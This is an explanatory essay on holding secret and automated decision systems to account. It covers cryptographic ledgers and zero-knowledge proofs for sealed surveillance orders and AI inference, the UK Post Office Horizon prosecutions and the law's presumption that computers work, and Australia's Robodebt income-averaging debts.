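Flock said it removed names and plates from its customers' logs to protect active investigations. US courts seal surveillance orders for the same reason. A judge may order an email company to hand over a suspect's messages, hide the order from the public and forbid the company to tell the suspect, who might otherwise destroy evidence or flee. The suspect can't contest the order until he learns of it.

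In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Frankle, Park and colleagues propose a way to put these orders on the public record without revealing their contents. They designed it for the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which lets law enforcement obtain users' data from technology companies. In 2016, Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement concerning 57,392 accounts, and the public knows this only because Google chose to publish the figures.

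The proposal builds on complaints by Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who ruled on such requests. Courts forget orders they have sealed, so temporary seals become permanent. Hardly anyone appeals, because the target doesn't know, the company saves money by complying, and an agency that loses would rather drop the matter than risk a bad precedent. Smith suggested a public cover sheet for every order, listing the kind of data, the suspected crime and the length of the seal. Criminals could read the cover sheets too, so the researchers looked for a method that reveals less.

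### Hiding a fact and proving it

A commitment is the hash of a fact joined to a long random number. It binds the sender to the fact without revealing it. For example, two friends playing rock, paper, scissors by text message can each send a commitment to her choice. Once both commitments have arrived, they send their choices and random numbers, and each recomputes the other's hash to check that it matches. Neither can see the other's choice early or change her own after committing.

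A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and his friend says they are different colours. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). If she does answer correctly 20 times in a row, he is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

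The proofs for court orders don't need a conversation, because a program produces a short file that anyone can check. Suppose a judge and a detective have each committed to an email address, using the random numbers r1 and r2:

```
public:  C1, C2
secret:  address, r1, r2
check:   C1 = H(address ‖ r1)
         C2 = H(address ‖ r2)
```

The proof shows a reader who sees only C1 and C2 that the detective knows one address and two random numbers that pass both checks, so the two commitments must hide the same address.

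### What each party posts

The ledger is a public list that people can add to but not edit. A Merkle tree with outside witnesses would serve. If a detective wants a suspected fraudster's emails, the process runs as follows:

1. The judge signs the order and posts a commitment to it, along with the date the seal expires. She writes her random number in the sealed order, because the detective will need it for his proof.
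2. The detective sends his request to the email company. He posts a commitment to the request and a proof that it matches the judge's order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and confirms that the request it received is the one the detective committed to. It sends the emails, then posts a commitment to what it sent and a proof that the order covered it.
4. When the seal expires, the judge publishes the order and her random number, and anyone can check them against her original commitment.

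A detective who swapped in his ex-girlfriend's address at step 2 could not produce a valid proof. In 2016 authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. With a ledger for wiretaps, a forger would have had no judge's commitment to match, and a phone company that checked would have seen that the proof was missing.

Frankle and colleagues built and timed only part of this. Their programs can prove that somebody knows what is inside a commitment, that two commitments hide the same text, or that one commitment hides the same text as some entry in a list. None of these proofs would show that the company sent only the emails from March if the order covered only March. The software they used can prove other statements in principle, but somebody would have to write each one.

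The list proof hides which order a request matches, because that link could reveal information. In a quiet district, a criminal who saw that the local judge had approved surveillance might guess whom it concerned. The detective can prove that his request matches one of the last 1,000 orders without revealing which one, and the judge can sign as an unnamed member of her court circuit.

### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

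The courts can also publish totals without any judge disclosing her own figures, using a method called secure multiparty computation. Say three judges have issued 4, 7 and 2 orders. Each splits her number into three random shares that add up to it and sends one share to each of three courts:

| | Court X | Court Y | Court Z | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 9 | −12 | 7 | 4 |
| Judge B | −3 | 15 | −5 | 7 |
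| Judge C | 20 | −6 | −12 | 2 |
| Total | 26 | −3 | −10 | 13 |

Each court adds up its own column and announces the result. The three results sum to 13, the correct total, and no court has seen any judge's number. In the full design, hundreds of judges each send one share to each of twelve federal appeals courts. The judges' numbers stay secret as long as at least one of the twelve courts keeps its shares private.

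The researchers measured the cost on a single 16-core computer that simulated all the courts:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Make a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes |
| Check that two commitments match | A few milliseconds |
| Check a match against a list of 1,000 | 338 milliseconds |
| Add up totals from 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |

Questions such as "how many courts issued more than ten orders to Google?" took much longer, up to tens of minutes. Use in real courts would add network delays, but the extra time seems trivial because a surveillance request already takes hours or days to process.

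Totals may be the least urgent part of the scheme. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) examines these letters, which the FBI uses to demand records without a judge's approval. It compares the companies' published figures with the government's and finds the two apparently consistent. But even accurate totals don't show whether any particular demand was proper.

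### Committing to a rule before using it

Sometimes the secret is the rule itself. If a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, cheats would avoid them. But a woman picked for an audit may wonder whether the program chose her or an official did. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, suggest that the agency make three commitments:

- A, to its decision rule, published before any tax returns arrive
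- B, to her tax return
- C, to the decision

The agency then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying A to B gives C. Because the agency uses the same A for everyone, the proofs also show that it applied one rule to all of them. If she sues, a court can order the agency to open the commitments and check their contents against what the agency published.

If a rule includes a lottery, an official could rerun the draw until he liked the result. To prevent this, the program should take all its randomness from one recorded starting number. The agency could compute that number by combining a number it committed to in advance with one the applicant wrote on her form, so that neither side controls the draw.

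Kroll and colleagues call the resulting property procedural regularity, meaning that the agency applied an announced set of rules consistently in each case. They make clear that this doesn't make the rules good. For example, a program that flagged everyone in one postcode would have procedural regularity if that were the announced rule.

A commitment also can't force anyone to open it. An agency can commit to gibberish or lose the random number needed to open the commitment. A court would know that something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that it could punish the agency and assume the worst, much as Colorado lets juries do when body camera footage is missing. The first kind of proof in the ledger scheme, which shows that the poster knows what the commitment contains, rules out a commitment that nobody could ever open, but it can't stop someone from destroying the key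 later.

### A face search and a plate search

Suppose the sheriff's office had posted commitments on the day it searched for the pharmacy thief. Some facts could be proved to the public at once, and the rest could stay sealed until an arrest:

| | Provable on the day, naming nobody | Opened later to the judge or the accused |
|---|---|---|
| Face search | The man in the warrant application is on the candidate list; the list has forty names | The photo, all forty names and scores, the software version |
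| Plate search | The plate was already in the file of an open case | The plate, the officer, the case, the sightings returned |

Case numbers don't stop an officer from tracking his ex-wife under the number of a real burglary, but the plate proof would help. If detectives committed each plate to a case file when it first came up, he would have to prove that her plate was among them. He could still add her plate to the burglary file first, but that would leave a dated entry that a supervisor could find. The proof would not work for searches without a known plate, such as a search for every red pickup near a bank.

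The warrant proof would have helped Paul Whitlock less, since he really was on the list. He needed the opening, meaning the file and its random numbers. The judge should get these with the warrant application, and his lawyer should get them when he is arrested.

People whom police never arrest are harder to help. If an officer searches a woman's license plate on a hunch and finds nothing, the ledger will eventually contain an entry whose seal has expired. A reporter could count the overdue entries and embarrass the department, but the woman can't ask for hers because nothing in the commitment identifies her. Someone would need to have a duty to write to her.

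Police may also refuse to open a commitment. Wexler's *Law Enforcement Privilege* describes a doctrine that lets police and prosecutors rely on secret investigative methods without telling the defence how they work. *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial answer, a working prototype that lets prosecutors prove claims about hidden software without disclosing it. The paper also considers how such a tool might affect cases in which nobody used it. A judge could ask a prosecutor who claims the privilege why he didn't supply a proof. But there is also a risk that judges will accept a proof instead of disclosure in cases like Whitlock's, where the defence needs to see the other 39 faces and no proof can replace them.

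### Proving which model ran

Proving that a committed rule gave a certain result takes little computation for a short program but a lot for a neural network, because the proof has to cover every calculation. The time needed has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) gives an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter language model (a token is a word or part of one). That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, and some newer systems prove the whole answer at once. The fastest system listed in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), from Attestable, proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, proving a 400-word police report would take about ten seconds.

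For a face search, the proof would have to cover both making the templates and comparing them. The networks that make templates are usually convolutional. Xia and colleagues report that one system produced more than nine proofs a second for networks of this type, though for other tasks. For the comparison, Awan and Collomosse (2026), in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, needed 6.7 seconds on a laptop to prove that a hidden template lies within a set distance of a public one, and about a third of a second to check the proof. They intended the method for a different use, helping people enforce rights over their likeness.

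Their proof would need work before a court could rely on it. It checks the distance but not that the hidden template is the one somebody committed to earlier, so someone could cheat by inventing a hidden template identical to the public one. One comparison also wouldn't show that Whitlock ranked first. That requires a comparison with every photo in the database, and at 6.7 seconds each, a million photos would take the laptop 77 days. Proving the comparisons in batches should be much faster.

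A sheriff's office wouldn't need to prove every search, though. Xia and colleagues recommend committing first and proving later, on demand or for a random sample. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to every intermediate value of a 7-billion-parameter model's run took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system took 388 seconds to prove the run in full. The office could commit to each search as it happened and prove it only if someone like Whitlock disputed the result, but it would have to keep the photo, the model and the database.

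Even a valid proof shows only that the committed model ran, and that model may be a poor one. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider can keep a model's design and size but choose weights that make it behave like a much smaller model, and the proof will still pass. The commitment becomes useful when it ties the model to a test. If NIST published a commitment to each face-matching program it tested, a defence expert could check that the police had used the same one. The company also needs to commit to a model before it sees the test data. In the certification process that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) sets out, the company sees the data first, so it could build a model that does well only on the test.

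### When nobody posts and nobody checks

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't make the ledger match real events. The agency and the company each have some reason to report the other, since a company that receives a request with no entry on the ledger would look complicit if it kept quiet. If they collude, they can post nothing, or post false entries that agree. The only safeguard then is a judge who refuses to admit evidence without matching entries, which doesn't help when the surveillance never reaches a court.

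Transparent decryption could close part of this gap. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols* (2023) describes a system in which the data is encrypted and several trustees each hold a share of the key. They use their shares only after seeing proof that the request meets agreed conditions, such as being on a public log. If plate-reader data were protected this way, an officer couldn't see any sightings until the search was logged. Transparent decryption has been proposed for search warrants and interception, and a company has begun building products on the idea. It fails if enough trustees collude, and it can't control data that someone has already decrypted and copied.

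The proofs also take the judge's order as given. Robert Dillon says an officer omitted from the warrant application a plate search that pointed away from him. If the court had used a ledger, the warrant would still have had a genuine commitment, and every later step could have matched it.

Proofs of the kind the researchers timed require keys generated from random numbers. Whoever generates the keys must then destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could prove false statements. The researchers suggest that the Supreme Court and other institutions generate the keys jointly, so that one honest participant is enough to prevent this.

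No US court seems to have adopted the ledger in the eight years since the paper appeared, and speed can't be the reason. The scheme relies on the public to check the proofs and report failures, but even Cloudflare, which had more reason to look than most people would, missed twelve bad certificates for its own address. A public defender's office with a paid analyst would check more dependably, particularly if a failed proof gave its lawyers grounds to have the evidence excluded.

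## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

Proof that a program ran as described does not show that its results were right. Horizon, the accounting software in British post offices, added up stamps, pensions and cash without using AI. It had a sealed record for years, but some of its totals were wrong. The Post Office treated those totals as proof of theft and prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that built and operated Horizon, held the records that could have cleared them.

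### From a shortfall to a charge

Subpostmasters are self-employed and run local branches, often inside a shop. From 1999 the Post Office moved them from older methods of accounting to Horizon, which worked out how much cash each branch should hold:

```
expected cash = opening cash + cash taken in − cash paid out
shortfall     = expected cash − cash counted
```

At the end of each accounting period, subpostmasters counted the money and signed a statement. Their contracts made them liable for a shortfall only if their own carelessness or error, or an assistant, had caused it. The Post Office generally demanded the money regardless. They could pay, accept a debt, or enter a false cash figure so that the branch could open the next morning. Entering a false figure is false accounting, which is a crime even if no money went missing.

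English law allows private prosecutions, so the Post Office could act as victim, investigator and prosecutor. It charged Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, with stealing about £36,000. According to the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office* (2021), the Post Office's investigator had found no evidence of theft. The Post Office dropped the theft charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting, on condition that she repay the money and not blame Horizon. Because she pleaded guilty, no court tested the £36,000 figure.

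### What Fujitsu sealed

Fujitsu copied each message from a branch counter to its data centre, collected the messages into files and stored a hash of each file. The High Court's *Bates v Post Office appendix 3* (2019), a glossary, identifies the hash function as MD5. Researchers showed in 2004 how to build two files with the same MD5 hash, but nobody has a practical way to alter an existing file and keep its hash. A later version of Horizon also numbered and signed each counter's messages, so a missing one would leave a gap.

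If the Post Office wanted data for a prosecution, it sent Fujitsu a request, and Fujitsu's staff

1. found the sealed files for that branch and period;
2. recomputed the hashes and compared them with the stored ones;
3. ran a query that picked out certain kinds of message and put them in a spreadsheet;
4. copied the spreadsheet to a disc and supplied a witness statement.

The hash check came before the query. It vouched for the sealed files, not for the spreadsheet that reached the court.

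Fujitsu held both the files and the hashes, so it could in principle have rewritten the store. The subpostmasters never had to prove that it did, because Horizon's failures had other causes.

### One bag of cash, four entries

In October 2015 a clerk in Dalmellington, in Scotland, scanned an £8,000 bag of cash that had come from another branch. The confirmation screen didn't close, so the clerk pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the same bag four times. If the branch had held £5,000 beforehand, the sums would have been:

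```
cash really there:   5,000 + 8,000     = 13,000
Horizon's figure:    5,000 + 4 × 8,000 = 37,000
shortfall:           37,000 − 13,000   = 24,000
```

All four delivery entries went into the sealed store, and their hashes would always match. Matching hashes prove that Horizon recorded four deliveries, but not that four bags arrived. Someone reading the entries could have seen that all four had the same bag number. When Fujitsu eventually searched for the pattern, it found 112 cases at 88 branches over five years. Staff had already corrected most of them branch by branch, without identifying the underlying fault.

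A sealed record can also omit something that happened. Angela Burke worked at a post office where Horizon failed in May 2016 just as a customer withdrew £150. She had handed over the money, but Horizon had no record of the withdrawal when it recovered, so the branch appeared to be £150 short. She traced the customer, who still had his receipt, and went with him to his bank for proof. Few people could do this for a shortfall of thousands of pounds made up of payments they couldn't identify.

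Burke was a witness in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case brought by 555 subpostmasters. In its judgment on Horizon's reliability, the High Court (2019) had to decide whether bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The two sides' experts agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 separate bugs had caused lasting errors. Mr Justice Fraser concluded that the original Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". He thought its replacement was better but still had many faults, and that the version introduced in 2017 was far better.

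The Post Office's expert argued that errors were too rare to account for the claimants' losses. The judge rejected his calculations, and a low error rate across all accounts doesn't show what share of the prosecuted shortfalls were false. For example, a hypothetical bug that created a large false shortfall in one monthly account in 10,000 would produce about 14 a year across 12,000 branches. The Post Office was winning roughly one conviction a week, so those 14 could have made up more than a quarter of its cases.

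### What the extracts left out

The sealed store could have settled many disputes, but the Post Office rarely consulted it. Its contract with Fujitsu came to include 720 data requests a year for more than 11,000 branches, and staff who decided whether a shortfall was genuine generally worked from management summaries. In quashing convictions, the Court of Appeal repeatedly noted that there was no sign the Post Office had obtained the audit data. Subpostmasters could look up only the last 42 days of transactions on the original system, and the Post Office usually locked them out when it suspended them.

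The extracts the Post Office did obtain could be misleading. In October 2012 a customer at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, paid a phone bill of £76.09. The connection failed, and Horizon automatically reversed the payment as part of its recovery. The data the Post Office looked at seemed to show that the subpostmaster had reversed it, as a thief would after pocketing the cash.

The subpostmaster denied cancelling the payment, and Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, asked Fujitsu to explain. Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, replied that the underlying logs could show that the reversal was automatic, but that this might be hard to confirm from the standard spreadsheet. In her 2013 report, Rose warned that such data "may be misinterpreted when giving evidence". To a defence expert, the spreadsheet would have appeared to show that the subpostmaster cancelled the payment, even with a valid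 hash for its source.

In 2010 Fujitsu also found that its query tool for the new version of Horizon no longer removed duplicate records, so spreadsheets made for prosecutions could list one transaction twice. Evidence at Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry included a warning in an internal Fujitsu ticket that this could cast doubt on spreadsheets already presented in court.

Hashing the spreadsheet would have preserved the mistake along with the data. To challenge an extract, a defendant needs the query that produced it and a way to run a different one.

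### The error logs

Fujitsu's support engineers recorded Horizon's faults in the Known Error Log, which described problems and how to deal with them, and in a separate system that held more than 200,000 support tickets. These were the most useful records a defendant could have had, because they showed what kinds of false shortfall Horizon could produce and how to recognise them.

One entry concerned the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, where a fault could record a transfer of cash or stock more than once. In 2006 a Fujitsu engineer wrote that the underlying problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Helpline staff often told subpostmasters who called about a shortfall that nobody else was having trouble.

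| Record | What it could show | What defendants typically got |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed audit store | Every message from the branch's counters | An extract, or nothing |
| Known Error Log | Known faults, their symptoms and workarounds | Nothing |
| Support tickets | Which branches a fault had hit, and when | Nothing |
| Log of Fujitsu's privileged users | Who had logged in with power to change data | Nothing |

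Even in *Bates*, where the claimants had lawyers and funding, they had to fight to get the error log. The Post Office called the log a red herring and said it belonged to Fujitsu. It also told the claimants that earlier versions of the entries no longer existed, but after the trial ended it disclosed that Fujitsu had kept thousands of them.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, did contest Horizon's figures before a jury in October 2010. Jenkins gave expert evidence for the prosecution. He had recently written a note on a bug in the new version of Horizon that had affected about 60 branches. Post Office lawyers received it days before the trial. Misra's branch had used the older version, so this bug cannot have caused her shortfall of about £74,000. But the papers the lawyers received also showed staff discussing whether to alter branch figures remotely and worrying that this could raise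 questions of tampering. The jury heard none of this and convicted her of theft. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. A Post Office lawyer hoped that the verdict would deter others from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about and that the Post Office could no longer rely on him as an expert. (Jenkins later told the inquiry that he had not understood an expert witness's duties.) Clarke also recommended a weekly call where staff would share Horizon problems in one place. Within weeks he wrote again because he had heard that someone had ordered staff to shred the minutes. Defendants convicted on Jenkins's evidence did not see either advice until 2020.

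### Changes from a distance

The Post Office maintained for years that nobody outside a branch could alter the branch's accounts. In 2015, after a former Fujitsu engineer said otherwise in a BBC documentary, the Post Office replied that there was no evidence for the claim. Fraser found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit and delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and had done so. On the original system, an inserted transaction could look as if it came from the branch.

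Such an entry would pass every hash check, because the system sealed it along with the genuine ones. The only protection would have been an independent record of what the engineers did, and Fujitsu's was poor. Until July 2015, its log of privileged users recorded when they logged on and off but not what they changed. Staff used one powerful set of permissions on the newer system more than 2,000 times.

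Most of these interventions were probably attempts to repair faults, and no court found that an engineer had set out to ruin a subpostmaster. But a careless repair could create a shortfall. If the system had logged each change with the engineer's name and notified the branch, a subpostmaster could have compared the date of the repair with the date the shortfall appeared.

### Appeals, an Act of Parliament and redress

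In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. In those 39 cases the prosecution had depended on Horizon, with no independent proof that any money was missing. The Post Office accepted that these defendants could not have had fair trials, but in most cases it denied that it had been wrong to prosecute them at all. The court disagreed, calling the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court". It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew, and had in effect required defendants to prove their innocence. The other three appeals failed because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those cases.

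The Court of Appeal (2021) quashed further convictions that summer, but the appeals went slowly. By early 2024 the courts had overturned only about a hundred of more than 900 convictions. Some of those convicted had died, and others did not want to return to court. Often the documents no longer existed, which made it hard to show that a conviction depended on Horizon.

Parliament responded with the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed convictions as soon as it became law that May, without anyone having to apply. In broad terms, it covers theft, fraud, false accounting and related offences in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, allegedly committed between 1996 and 2018 by people working in post offices that were using Horizon. Scotland passed its own Act.

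Overturning verdicts wholesale is unusual and uncomfortable for a legislature, and ministers accepted that the Act would clear some guilty people. The alternative was to leave hundreds of innocent people convicted while courts looked for files that the Post Office had lost or never created. The Act excludes convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld, so a person who appealed early and lost can be worse off than one who never appealed.

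By 31 July 2026 the government and the Post Office had paid about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026):

| Scheme | Whom it is mainly for | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | People who suffered shortfalls but had no conviction and did not sue | £1,026 million |
| Appeals from that scheme | People dissatisfied with their offer | £17 million |
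| Group Litigation Order Scheme | Claimants in *Bates* | £235 million |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People cleared by the 2024 Acts | £319 million |
| Overturned Convictions (now closed) | People cleared by the courts | £68 million |

More than 60% of the money has therefore gone through a scheme for people who were never convicted. Most of them simply paid the alleged shortfalls. The *Bates* claimants settled in 2019 for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left them about £12 million, or some £20,000 each. Although they had won the judgment that exposed Horizon's faults, they needed a second scheme to be compensated properly.

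The inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of Horizon.

### How the law came to trust computers

For most of the 1980s and 1990s, English prosecutors had to show that a computer was working before they could rely on its output. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer-produced document inadmissible as evidence of what it stated unless two things were shown: there were no reasonable grounds to think that misuse of the computer had made the document inaccurate, and either the computer had been operating properly throughout or any fault had not affected the document.

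In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. It thought the test was increasingly impractical for networks, where a prosecutor might need to vouch for many machines, and of little benefit, because most computer errors were either obvious at once or caused by data-entry mistakes. The extra £24,000 at Dalmellington was neither obvious at once nor caused by a data-entry mistake. Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and the change took effect in 2000, as Horizon was spreading across the country.

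Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on it must prove that it was working correctly.

In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, computer scientist Harold Thimbleby acknowledges that the presumption speeds up litigation by avoiding technical examination. If no one disputes when a text message arrived, calling an engineer to vouch for the phone would waste time. Thimbleby also calls for a new system of regulation for computers.

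Horizon shows how hard it can be to rebut the legal presumption that a computer system works. Prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably help the defence, but under the presumption an error log looks irrelevant until the defendant raises a specific fault, and she needs the log to know which fault to raise. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed is unlikely to be available without access to the system. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, accepted in February 2026 that the presumption could be "an enormous obstacle for defendants", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*.

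### Would section 69 have saved them?

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 would probably not have prevented the Horizon prosecutions by itself. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords held that a store detective who knew the tills could satisfy section 69 by testifying that they had been working without trouble. The Post Office could easily have found such a witness.

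Fujitsu's staff kept using the section's language after its repeal. In their standard witness statement, they said that the computer had been operating properly "at all material times", or that any fault had not affected the information. One employee used the same paragraph in *Bates*, and Fraser found that Fujitsu had a "party line" for such statements.

The Post Office also supplied some branches with Capture, an earlier accounting program, in the 1990s, while section 69 was in force. Lord Beamish, a longstanding campaigner for subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that Capture's software was wrong and that it relied on corrupted floppy disks. The government has agreed to pay compensation. In March 2026 the first appeal against a Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)).

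The Ministry of Justice blamed the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and the Court of Appeal's reasoning supports that. But the legal presumption that computers work correctly made those failures easier. If prosecutors had been required to prove in each case that Horizon was reliable, they would have had some reason to ask Fujitsu for its error log, and a lawyer who had read the log could not honestly have approved the next prosecution.

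### What could replace the presumption

Reformers have proposed several replacements:

| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Restore section 69 | The prosecution shows that the computer was working | Covers every text message; a stock statement might satisfy it |
| Reliability test on challenge | The court must be reasonably satisfied, unless nobody challenges the evidence or could reasonably do so | Defendants need the records to mount a challenge |
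| Tiers by complexity | The prosecution bears the burden, which depends on how complex the system is | Somebody has to sort systems into tiers |
| Two-stage disclosure | The prosecution supplies error logs, change records and audits first, and more if they raise doubts | The vendor may hold the records |

In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would restore section 69. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity, linked the amendment to the arrival of AI and deepfakes in criminal cases. Levitt objected that it would apply to emails, medical records and driving licence printouts, and could bring the courts "to a standstill". In her second attempt, in March, Chakrabarti proposed the reliability test, which dealt with much of that objection because nobody would need to vouch for a text message that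 both sides accept.

It would have done little for Jo Hamilton, though, because she pleaded guilty, so the figures would have gone in as unchallenged evidence. Someone in her position needs the error log before entering a plea. Two-stage disclosure, proposed by a group including Thimbleby and the barrister Paul Marshall, would do that best. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) proposes the tiers, which could be combined with two-stage disclosure so that a bank's accounting system required fuller disclosure than a car park's ticket machine.

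Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for subpostmasters since before *Bates*, relayed a letter from Levitt on the rules in other countries. France requires digital evidence to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict authentication process. Arbuthnot observed that their courts had not ground to a halt (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). Authentication would not have stopped the Horizon prosecutions, since most of the false entries were authentic Horizon records. Germany's protocols come closer to addressing the problem because they test the systems themselves.

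### The government's answer so far

The Ministry of Justice asked for views between January and April 2025. It suggested that reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as the output of accounting systems like Horizon and automated fraud detectors, but not evidence that a device merely captures, such as emails, photographs and breathalyser readouts. Excluding breathalyser readouts is hard to defend, because a breathalyser calculates its reading, and the errors in the Alcotest's code show why somebody may need to check the calculation.

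The ministry promised a summary of the responses "in due course" but does not seem to have published one. In February 2026 Levitt said officials were still evaluating the evidence. By the March debate Arbuthnot had the impression that she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, rather than legislation. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment on that understanding, and the bill became law without it.

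The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on "hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer", with rules to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting it. Under one such condition, in the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, that information must be proved accurate. Better enforcement would help with typing errors, but the Act also presumes that the machine was properly set up, and that presumption would remain. In Dalmellington, the bag did contain £8,000, so the information entered was correct and the fault arose in how the software then processed it.

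The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect in October. It did not change the hearsay rules, and the presumption remains in force.

Arbuthnot also asked Levitt to follow the matter up in the civil courts, which have their own rules. The Post Office had sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £26,000 that he had repeatedly reported to its helpline. He could not afford a lawyer for the trial. In 2007 the judge held that no flaw in Horizon had been demonstrated and found against him, and the Post Office's costs of £321,000 made him bankrupt.

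## Automated welfare debts and fraud findings

The Post Office had to go to court to convict or bankrupt a subpostmaster, but a benefits agency usually doesn't. It can decide that somebody owes money, send a notice, and take the money from their wages or tax refund unless they object in time. In the 2010s two agencies automated most of this process. Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme now known as Robodebt, and Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran a program called MiDAS. Both could go wrong even if no record was lost or altered, because the people accused never saw the records that mattered.

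### A year's pay, spread evenly

Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Using a method called income averaging, the department took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the fortnightly income they had reported to Centrelink, the government's benefits service.

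Take an invented casual worker, Mia, who packs fruit from July to December and earns A$2,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 in all. Then the work stops. From January to June she earns nothing, tells Centrelink so, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. The program calculates:

```
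averaged income:    26,000 / 26             = 1,000 a fortnight
benefit reduction:  0.5 × (1,000 − 100)     =   450 a fortnight
"overpayment":      450 × 13 fortnights     = 5,850
```

Mia owes nothing, because she had no income in any fortnight for which Centrelink paid her. The program assigned half her wages to months when she had no job. The same bill would have been correct if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, and nobody can distinguish the two cases from the annual total.

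Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who gave expert evidence on robodebt, writes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that income averaging assumed people earned steadily throughout the year. He thinks this was especially unlikely for students, since Australia's tax and academic years don't coincide.

### Asking for old payslips

In its first letter, the department mentioned a difference between the tax office's figure and Centrelink's, and asked the recipient to confirm or update her income. Mia would have seen A$26,000, which is correct, and might well have confirmed it. The letter gave her no reason to think the timing of her income mattered.

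If a recipient didn't supply enough information to explain the difference, the department declared a debt. In practice, recipients needed payslips or bank statements showing what they had earned in each fortnight. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so a letter in 2016 could concern a casual job that had ended five years earlier, with an employer that no longer existed. The department had the legal power to ask employers for pay records, and before Robodebt its staff had often used it. The savings came partly from making recipients collect the records themselves.

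Whoever claims a debt normally has to show that it exists, but Robodebt treated the department's estimate as a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The presumption that computers work correctly similarly left subpostmasters to disprove Horizon's figures. Through Robodebt, the Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them by deducting it from later benefits, intercepting tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts.

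### The Amato case

Some people appealed, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The department accepted those decisions but kept pursuing other debts based on averaging. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on benefits, so people who later received debt letters could not learn that earlier appeals had succeeded.

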